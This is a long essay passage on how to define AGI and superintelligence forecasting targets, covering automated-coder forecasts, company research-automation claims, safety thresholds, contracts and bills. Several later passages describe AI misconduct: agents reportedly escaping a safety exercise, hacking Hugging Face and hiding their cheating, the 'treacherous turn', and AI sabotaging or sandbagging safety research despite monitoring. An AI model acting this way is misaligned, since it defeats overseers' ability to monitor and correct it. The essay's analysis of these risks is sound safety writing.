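If skill E gains only five points a year, human-level AI, defined as matching people at all five skills, moves from year eight to year 16. Superintelligence with one exception still arrives in year 11, five years before human-level AI. This order is possible because only the definition of superintelligence allows an exception. If both definitions allow one, human-level AI arrives in year six. So the earlier assumption that human-level AI will come no later than superintelligence, and should therefore be easier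 to predict, holds only if both definitions treat missing skills the same way.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" as a forecasting error. In Wiblin's summary of the same interview, Ord argues that even if self-improvement produced an extraordinarily intelligent system inside a data centre, that system might lack the abilities needed to transform the economy immediately. It could design machines well enough to start the intelligence explosion Good described, yet still fail Altman's test because it couldn't run a company.

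## Targets defined by a single job or by effects on the world

An AI that can design better AI but can't run a company would be neither human-level nor superintelligent by most definitions, yet planners would have good reason to worry about it. Human-level AI and superintelligence may therefore be the wrong targets. People mostly care about human-level AI because of what they expect to happen around the time it arrives. AI might speed up research, replace large numbers of workers, become able to seize power, or deserve moral consideration. Each of these has its own threshold, and AI could probably reach most of them without matching people at everything.

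"Human-level" is a proxy for these thresholds that gets worse as they approach. Suppose AI can greatly speed up its own development by 2030 but doesn't gain the last human skill until 2040. That ten-year gap would matter little to someone forecasting in 1990 with an uncertainty of 40 years, but someone planning in 2028 around the correct date of 2040 would be ten years late in preparing for the speed-up. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, so HLMI is especially likely to come after the events people should prepare for.

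Machines can also get a result without the skills that people use to get it. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had a worse feel for the game than their opponents and made up for it by searching more moves. Some Go programs that could beat top players had a weakness that intermediate players learned to exploit. A list of skills that AI lacks is therefore reassuring only if AI would need those skills to do what we are worried about. As *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* points out, an AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous.

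In other cases, human level may not be enough. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers gains one AI exactly as good and as expensive as a human researcher, its research staff grows by 0.1%. For research to speed up dramatically, the AI must have some advantage over people, such as being cheap to copy.

"Human-level AI" is still useful in public debate because the phrase is short and familiar. Forecasters can be more specific, and they have tried several alternatives.

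### Transformative AI

One alternative is to define the target by AI's effects on the world. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI with at least as big an impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does well on two of the five questions for a target, because it tracks what people care about and AI could not meet it through a trick.

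This target does badly on timing, as targets based on economic effects usually do. It is also hard to tell when it has been met, just as historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began.

Effects also depend on more than the AI. If two countries have the same models and one bans them from offices and hospitals, AI might be transformative only in the other. A forecaster therefore has to predict laws, investment and public opinion as well as technical progress.

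Definitions based on effects also leave unclear which AI counts as transformative. Suppose this year's AI would transform society over 20 years if progress stopped today, while next year's would do it in two. Next year's AI would bring about the change, but this year's would have been enough. Some forecasters think existing AI would eventually transform society without further progress. If they are right, and AI counts when it would have been enough, the date has already passed.

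Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report forecasting transformative AI, gave a more concrete example of a system that would have such an impact, a "virtual professional" that can do most remote jobs. This program is much easier to forecast than a new industrial revolution, but it is still human-level AI, restricted to remote work. Karnofsky's definition explains why the event matters, but the forecast is still about AI matching people at their jobs.

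### Automating science

Karnofsky also proposed a target defined by what AI does, called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). He argues that AI able to automate human research and development is enough for explosive impacts, even if it doesn't count as AGI. A commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggested using PASTA instead of "human level". The post's author liked the idea but wondered whether the bar was a bit too high.

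A target defined as the automation of research needs to specify what share of research AI must automate, because AI that automated half of it could already have large effects. The definition also needs a rule for physical work. If AI designs every experiment in a drug laboratory and people only handle the test tubes, two judges could disagree about whether the laboratory's research is automated.

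PASTA is easier to connect to present evidence than transformative AI is, because AI already does some research tasks and forecasters can track which ones it takes over. It should also come earlier, because AI has to automate research before the resulting discoveries change society, but the warning could be short if Karnofsky is right about explosive impacts. AI could meet the target by a trick if the measure were the number of scientific papers, which it could easily inflate, but inventions that other people use would be harder to fake.

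### The point of no return

The point of no return is the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It is the most important date for planners, because they must act before then to have a significant effect. It could come well before human-level AI. For example, AISafety.info notes that an AI with powerful hacking skills and few other abilities might be practically impossible to shut down.

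As a forecasting target, however, it is almost unusable. The day could pass without anyone noticing. Even someone who could see the entire future would have trouble naming it, because they would also need to know what would have happened if people had acted differently. There may not be a single day, since influence can fade gradually. If people could cut the risk by half in a given year, by a quarter three years later and by a tenth three years after that, the date depends on what counts as "significantly".

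People can forecast it only by breaking it down into narrower events, such as an AI copying itself to computers that its developers can't find. Some of these events would themselves be reasonable targets.

### The automated coder

Since 2025, single jobs have become prominent targets, especially programming and AI research. The AI Futures Project's main target is the automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count this milestone as reached once the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human programmers rather than stop using AI for coding. They chose this job because they expect AI that automates coding to speed up the development of better AI.

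This definition compares AI with a company's whole engineering staff, so nobody has to choose between the median engineer and the best one as the benchmark. It also covers both cost and quality, since a company would consider both. But no company is likely to face the choice it depends on. Companies will go on using both engineers and AI, so an observer would have to guess which they would rather lose. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know AI had reached the milestone. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked where a company without coders would find managers who understand code.

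Unintended changes could meet the definition too. After several years of relying on AI, engineers might forget how to work without it. A company would then be more willing than before to part with its engineers, even though the AI had not improved.

The first commenter also described the opposite problem. AI might make software development ten or a hundred times faster while companies still needed a few engineers for something it couldn't do. Most of what people expect from an automated coder would then have happened without one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an Anthropic risk report on similar grounds, because its argument misses the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it. (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude.)

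### How much faster are programmers now?

The AI Futures Project first predicted when the automated coder would arrive from METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It is also uncertain whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this growth could by itself move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

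In August 2026, the forecasters added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift. Their simplest version assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

T = d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

- T is the number of months until there is an automated coder.
- d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles.
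- A is the speed-up that an automated coder would give.
- u is the speed-up today.

The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. After subtracting 1, the speed-up has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

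The result isn't very sensitive to the definition of the target. If an automated coder required a speed-up of 32, it would arrive only about four months later. The present speed-up matters more:

| Speed-up today | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest figure from a METR study | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

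All three dates use Kokotajlo's other two estimates. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join its study. Anthropic's staff may have the opposite bias. Their reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. On the second of the five questions, this target connects to something happening today, but estimates of the speed-up vary enough to move the date by more than two and a half years.

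All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. They acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced the parameters they chose. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### From code to research

Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers do other things too. In a note about Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses a standard economic model to convert one into the other:

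U = M^β

- U is the factor by which research speeds up.
- M is the factor by which the amount of code increases.
- β is the share of their time that researchers spend on coding.

If β is one half, eight times as much code makes research about 2.8 times as fast. This assumes that AI helps only with code, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. The simpler METR model, by Thomas Kwa, doesn't allow that substitution. In that model, if AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, research speeds up by at most 1 / (1 − f), so automating half the work can at most double the speed, however much code AI writes.

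Kwa uses a different target, the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development, which his model predicts for 2032. In his model, AI never automates the last fraction of the work, yet research output still grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. With a percentage target, the date doesn't depend on the single hardest task. But someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and the list will change as researchers spend more of their time on the tasks AI can't do.

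### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot, even though their target is specific. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI automating coding in 2027. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast behind it, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times longer than the other forecasters did. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

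The project's November update is about a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that one would exist before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI substantially.

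The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and a guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A specific definition has helped the forecasters explain the change, but it hasn't kept their dates stable. Its main advantage is that a forecast for 2027 can soon be tested, if people can agree on what a company would rather do.

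### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has its own single-job targets. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman set September 2026 as the date for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

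OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence bears on each part of that definition differently:

| Part of the definition | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Can carry out research tasks | Success rates generally rose from January to July, but the definition sets no minimum rate |
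| Well-defined tasks | The analysis includes only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's AI classifier could determine |
| Under human direction | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention |
| Tasks that take a few days | The intervention figure is for tasks of no more than one working day |

The interventions don't contradict the claim, since the definition allows for human direction, but they make it hard to say how much of the work the system did. An intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to telling the system that its whole approach was wrong. Longer tasks also seem to need more help. OpenAI says that agents need significant steering, especially as tasks become more complex, and a three-day task is at least three times as long as any in the 4–8 hour group.

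Much of the other evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. The figure could also easily rise without any improvement in AI, because an agent that takes twice as long to do the same job counts for twice as many workdays.

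Some of the evidence is closer to real research. Each OpenAI researcher is running more experiments, although the company notes that it also has much more computing power. Researchers ask fewer questions in an internal help channel, and one team ended its regular sessions for help with failed experiments after nobody came. High-level planning remains a tiny share of what the agents produce.

OpenAI judged the result itself. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. In OpenAI's defence, the task length was not new in September. In March, according to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), the intern was already supposed to handle tasks that take a person a few days. That article called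 the intern "autonomous", however, while the September definition has it working under human direction, so the two could describe very different systems.

The question "Will OpenAI announce an automated research intern by the end of September 2026?" passes the clairvoyance test, and an outsider could easily have resolved it. But it covers only the announcement. An outsider would have had more trouble checking whether the system could do what OpenAI claimed, because the tasks, the records and the classifier were all inside the company.

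A better question would have specified a judge and a pass mark in advance. For example, outside researchers could have picked 50 tasks that had each taken OpenAI's staff three days, given them to the system with no further help, and marked the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The system would pass if it succeeded at half of the tasks. This test would be possible, though it would be expensive and OpenAI would have to reveal some of its research.

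OpenAI's goal for March 2028 has the same weakness. The company describes an AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance AI and make it safer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described to Heaven "a whole research lab in a data center", which is much larger than one researcher. Altman has said that the company may completely fail to reach this goal, but it will be hard to tell whether it has failed until someone specifies whether the goal is one researcher or a whole lab.

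The intern did give planners an early warning. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published an essay at the same time calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's post also argues that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) joked that this term is OpenAI's "new AGI" and noted that the post doesn't spell out the abbreviation RSI. If he is right, OpenAI has replaced a vague general target with another term whose meaning people can stretch.

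### Anthropic's index

Anthropic measures a share of work instead of announcing that AI has reached a particular job. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

- **AL0:** AI isn't involved.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
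- **AL4:** AI leads, and can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works with no human involvement.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

Forecasters can extrapolate from a sliding scale, but two data points don't show what kind of curve to use. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, it is better to extrapolate the odds, which rose by a factor of 35, from about 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3. Another 35-fold rise would bring the share to 92% by the same date. Both projections treat "less than 1%" as exactly 1%.

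The index also depends on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks. The company drew on internal records such as Slack messages. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. If cheap agents take on thousands of small jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, Claude's share could rise even though people do as much as before. Counting only the tasks that staff did in 2025 would avoid this, but that list would slowly become irrelevant.

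As with OpenAI's intern, the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that it has to be, because public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Epoch AI tried to get evidence from outside by using language models to estimate how long the work in a public code repository would have taken an engineer without AI, but says its results fall short of causal evidence. Letting outsiders examine the internal evidence is more promising. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'. If these evaluators calculated the index themselves, they could credibly settle a question such as "Will Claude lead half of this work by August 2027?"

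### What a single job leaves out

These single-job targets all restrict human-level AI to one occupation. They still compare AI with humans, whether an intern, a staff of engineers or the best researchers in the world. Giving up generality leaves forecasters with fewer skills to define and ties the targets more closely to work that AI is doing now. It also removes most of the dispute about which tasks count, although "AI research" is still broad enough to include choosing what to work on, which OpenAI's researchers mostly do themselves.

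A forecast for one job gives little information about AI's other abilities. An AI might be able to persuade voters or help someone make a biological weapon before it could replace a company's engineers, and a forecaster watching only for the automated coder would miss these dangers. Companies' safety policies therefore set separate thresholds for some of them.

Coding targets also leave out physical work. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote software to control a robot dog that was supposed to fetch a beach ball. Human teams in the original version began by steering the dog with a handheld controller, but the researchers had to leave out this step for Claude because it has no hands. A model could do very well on every coding target and still be no use for jobs that require manual work.

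Supporters of a general target can reply that nobody knows which ability will matter most, and that a broad definition covers dangers that a list of single-job targets would miss because nobody has thought of them. The AI Futures Project seems to accept part of this argument, because alongside the coder it forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One reader of its April update doubted that AI would equal expert mechanical engineers any time soon, and asked whether the definition covered spatial tasks such as designing a machine with hundreds of parts. It does cover them, so the general forecast could prove wrong because of mechanical engineering even if the coding forecast were right.

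Another possible reply is that coding matters mainly because general ability would soon follow. The automated coder would then be an early sign of the general target, not a replacement for it. Its usefulness as a sign depends on the time between them, which the forecasters are unsure about. Halstead adjusted the project's model to allow for delays it leaves out, and gave a one-in-four chance that the interval must last at least six months. He also thought AI would speed up the production of computer hardware, which makes very long intervals less likely. But he left some chance that the interval has no upper limit, so he did not rule out general ability arriving many years after the automated coder.

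## Which target serves planning: company policies, contracts and laws

A company or government that wants to be ready for dangerous AI must plan before forecasters agree on a date. Premise 5 of the argument for human-level targets was that the consequences these plans must cover begin at about human level. Whether that is true depends on which part of a plan we mean.

A plan needs a trigger, an observable event that prompts people to act, and a range, the situations it is built to handle. For example, a town might evacuate when the river reaches four metres and rely on a barrier that can hold back seven. Setting both at seven metres would delay the evacuation until water came over the barrier. A plan for AI can likewise use one target as its trigger and another as its range.

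Human-level AI would probably come too late to serve as a trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Gizmodo notes that the attack was far less disastrous than the scenarios in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but any sensible plan would cover it. It happened while people still disagreed about whether any AI was at human level.

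The US government already uses a narrower trigger. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, under which developers may ask the government to assess whether a model meets a classified threshold for cyber capability. A model could meet this threshold and still be far below human level at most other tasks. Officials can act on the threshold, but outsiders can't write a forecasting question about it because it is secret. Premise 4, that someone must be able to tell whether the event has happened, is easier to satisfy in planning than in public forecasting because only the people carrying out the plan need to know.

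### Planning for the 99th percentile

Human-level AI may still be a good choice for a plan's range. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from significantly harming humanity. They plan for "Exceptional AGI", a level that Morris and colleagues defined as matching or exceeding the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

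They don't accept premise 5 as worded, because they say that different harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level marks where the dangers begin. They chose Exceptional AGI to have something concrete to discuss. The plan covers some abilities beyond the human level and leaves out others:

| Covered | Left for later |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, reasoning models and agents that use tools | Goals that change because the AI learns so much while it is working |
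| Concepts and skills that unaided people don't easily understand | Superintelligence |
| AI that does AI research in much the way people do | AI that directly edits its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour |

Shah and colleagues leave out superintelligence because they expect it to have abilities that nobody has thought of yet, and safeguards against unknown abilities are hard to design. Safeguards based on little evidence are also more likely to do harm or be unnecessary.

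Waiting is reasonable only if the evidence will arrive in time. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers should see each new danger coming. They acknowledge that a single step from chatbots to AI that makes all human work obsolete would very likely cause a major problem that nobody foresaw.

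This assumption doesn't guarantee much time. Suppose a plan covers three years of progress at today's rate. If AI then makes research ten times faster, developers will make that progress in less than four months. Shah and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration plausible, and they propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally at first, because both involve running experiments and building datasets, but they say the longer term is hard to predict.

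Someone also has to watch for the dangers that a plan leaves for later, and the plan needs a trigger for extending it to cover them. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues set aside the danger that an AI's goals might change, partly because AI seemed poor at learning new skills on the spot, which is what the ARC-AGI puzzles test. Seventeen months later, GPT-6 Astra did well on a newer set, ARC-AGI-3, so that reason is now much weaker. The result doesn't show that AI's goals now drift, since learning a puzzle game is very different from rethinking one's goals, and Shah and colleagues had other reasons too.

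### Triggers in company policies

Companies decide when to act on plans like this by testing models for particular abilities. In the approach Shah and colleagues describe for misuse, developers identify the ability that would let someone cause severe harm, match it to a score on a set of tests, and forecast when a model will reach that score so that they can have safeguards ready. If a model scores well below that level, they can argue that it lacks the ability.

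AI research has thresholds of its own, because AI that does such research could speed up its own development. The policies that three companies published in the first half of 2025 included these:

| Policy | Threshold based on a job | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
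| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Can do all the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost | Progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024 |

Job-based thresholds define human-level AI for a single occupation, but the reference group ranges from one newcomer to a whole team. People can also disagree about who counts as a "very good mid-career engineer." Speed-based thresholds avoid this by comparing progress with a fixed past period, which doesn't change as researchers get better tools.

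Speed is a late trigger, however, because a company can be sure that the pace of progress has doubled only after it has stayed fast for a while. The pace could also double for other reasons, such as a much larger budget for computing power. A company that uses both thresholds can treat the job threshold as an early warning and the speed threshold as confirmation.

These companies measure their own systems against their own thresholds. OpenAI's research intern didn't by itself reach the threshold in the company's 2025 framework, because an intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer the threshold describes. Only OpenAI has the records showing how close it came. Companies also revise these policies, so a forecast about a threshold should specify the version.

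### When people can't check the work

The main argument against a plan that ends at human level is that its safeguards may stop working on more capable systems, even if its trigger is good. Developers train AI partly by judging its work and rewarding what they consider good, which works only while they can tell good work from bad.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo. Someone who doesn't understand why a move is good can only reward moves that look good, and a system trained this way will learn to make its work look good. In Go, a mistaken judgment eventually shows up in the result. If an AI designs a safety method for its successor, the mistake might not show up until the successor is already running.

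Testing weaker systems may not show whether stronger ones will be safe. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with goals its developers didn't intend behaves well while it is weak, because it understands that they would otherwise change it or shut it down. Once they can no longer stop it, it pursues its own goals. If such an AI is possible, good behaviour at human level is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous system that was waiting would behave the same way as a safe one.

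Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers also won't get a second attempt. Developers can test their methods only before AI is able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. Shah and colleagues mention a similar case from the Manhattan Project, where scientists had to rule out in theory that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere, because they couldn't safely test this.

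On this view, a plan that ends at human level leaves out the most dangerous part. It could succeed at every stage that can be tested safely, then fail at the one stage that allows no second attempt. Its early success could even add to the danger by persuading a company that it was safe to continue.

This argument is strongest if there is a sharp change between AI that people can correct and AI that they can't. If AI's abilities grow gradually, developers might catch a system that acts against them too early, and learn from it. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that AI systems can reveal bad behaviour before they are powerful enough to get away with it, but it can't show whether a more capable system would have waited.

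Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to help people keep checking AI's work once it passes the human level. For example, two copies of a model could look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. The judge would then only have to understand the explanation, which may be much easier than finding the flaw. They think an overseer could probably supervise a moderately more capable system this way, "even if it would not work with superintelligence". They therefore partly agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence, but disagree more about whether developers can safely reach it in steps.

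### Letting AI make the next AI safe

Shah and colleagues expect AI to have automated much of the relevant research before superintelligence exists. If people can make one generation of AI trustworthy, it could help make the next one trustworthy, perhaps better than people would. Shah and colleagues call this "bootstrapping", and it is the best reason to plan around human-level AI, because developers would then need to solve only the first part of the problem themselves.

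The chance that bootstrapping works is:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

- P is the chance that the last generation is trustworthy.
- q₁ is the chance that people succeed in making the first generation trustworthy.
- q₂ is the chance that the second generation is trustworthy if the first one is, and so on.
- n is the number of generations.

If every step has a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten steps is about 60%. But if each generation is better at safety work than the last, so that the risk of failure halves at every step, the chance is about 90%. Whether bootstrapping is a good plan therefore depends on whether AI gets better at safety work faster than the work gets harder. We can't yet estimate these probabilities from experience, so the formula can clarify what the two sides disagree about but can't settle it.

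Critics can reply that the first step may be the hardest to verify. To use AI for safety research, developers must already trust it or be able to check what it produces. Shah and colleagues accept that their plan's second line of defence, which uses monitoring and restricted access to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI can do, doesn't make bootstrapping possible. An AI that is kept from stealing files might still do less than its best when working on the next AI, or sabotage the research in ways that are hard to notice.

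Even if bootstrapping works, a plan that relies on it has to cover superintelligence. People start handing over the work to AI at about the level of human researchers, but the plan succeeds only if the later systems are safe too. Planners can ask whether a method keeps working as AI becomes more capable without defining superintelligence exactly, much as an engineer can test a flood barrier at higher and higher water levels without defining a great flood. The vagueness described in premise 3 is therefore a serious problem for a target used as a trigger, but a much smaller one for a plan that covers a range of capabilities.

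### AGI in a contract

Contracts need clear triggers because the two sides may benefit from different answers about whether a trigger has been met. OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, one of its main investors, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Declaring AGI early could benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

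In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI. They would consider it achieved when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit test doesn't measure whether an AI has reached human level. A company could make that much from advertising on a chatbot that is far from human level, while an AI that could do every job might make almost nothing if competitors sold equally good systems at cost. The test is also harder to apply than it looks, because it depends on profits that the systems *could* generate, so someone would have to judge a financial forecast before the money came in.

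Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an expert panel, instead of OpenAI's board, has the final say on whether AGI has been reached, but the companies didn't publish a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

The new terms also made the decision less important. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The companies could agree on these dates without agreeing on what AGI is, and the dates limited how much either could lose in a dispute about it.

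### A statement and a bill on superintelligence

Critics of AI companies have mostly focused on stopping superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which describes the companies' goal as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in".

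The statement is clear enough for a public appeal, because people can oppose building such a system without agreeing on exactly where superintelligence begins. It would be incomplete as a law, because it doesn't name anyone to decide whether a system is superintelligent or whether scientists have reached a consensus.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from March 2026, quotes this statement and a 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter compares AI with another AI instead of with people. Researchers could give both systems the same tests, although they would still have to decide which tests show that one is "more powerful". The comparison also went out of date quickly, since by 2026 it would have covered many ordinary models. The bill would instead stop the construction of new AI data centres,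 which inspectors can see without measuring intelligence.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Their own descriptions of what it would ban changed within three weeks:

- **3 September:** AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.
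- **23 September:** AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, has the earlier wording. The later wording is in their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, even if it isn't better than people at most things.

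The first version is closer to human-level AI than to most definitions of superintelligence. It would clearly cover Exceptional AGI, which DeepMind's plan treats as a stage before superintelligence, so such a system would have been illegal as superintelligence. Depending on which people and tasks count, it might even have covered systems that already existed.

The second version is stricter, but unlike Good's and Bostrom's definitions, it doesn't require AI to be *far* better than people. It resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence but wants companies to build AGI could find that the bill bans both.

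The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the sponsors' concern, but nobody could safely test it directly. Officials would have to infer this ability from narrower tests, such as whether an AI can hack computers, copy itself or resist being shut down. They would then have to decide how many of the tested abilities together are enough.

That decision would fall to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models before release and order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous ones. People who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they prohibit, so developers could challenge a definition that left it unclear whether their model was legal.

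Officials could enforce part of the bill without having to recognise superintelligence or wait for it to exist. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until the new department had set safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, and the bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it.

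### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term.

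The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines "Super Intelligence" the way US law defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people. It probably includes film recommendation programs and chess programs from the 1990s.

This is one of the few definitions of superintelligence that present systems clearly meet, because the order sets no level of ability. It also makes the word harder to use in forecasting questions. "Will the US government say that it has used superintelligence by 2027?" would once have been about a huge technical advance, but an agency could now make the answer yes by applying the order's term to its spam filter. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, agencies could call the same filter "Super Intelligence" while enforcing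 a ban on "artificial superintelligence", a term with a quite different meaning.

The order doesn't change any statute or apply to private companies (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026), but it started a process that could matter later.

The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and say whether it should replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress could put a new definition into law. The proposal was still pending when Arnold & Porter wrote on 2 November, and the order doesn't specify whether the government will publish it.

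Until then, readers will have to work out what each document means by "superintelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that federal language may diverge from the terms used in state laws, international standards and companies' own rules. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by stating the required abilities in the question instead of using the word.

### Counting operations instead

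These texts leave the decision about whether AI has reached the threshold to very different people:

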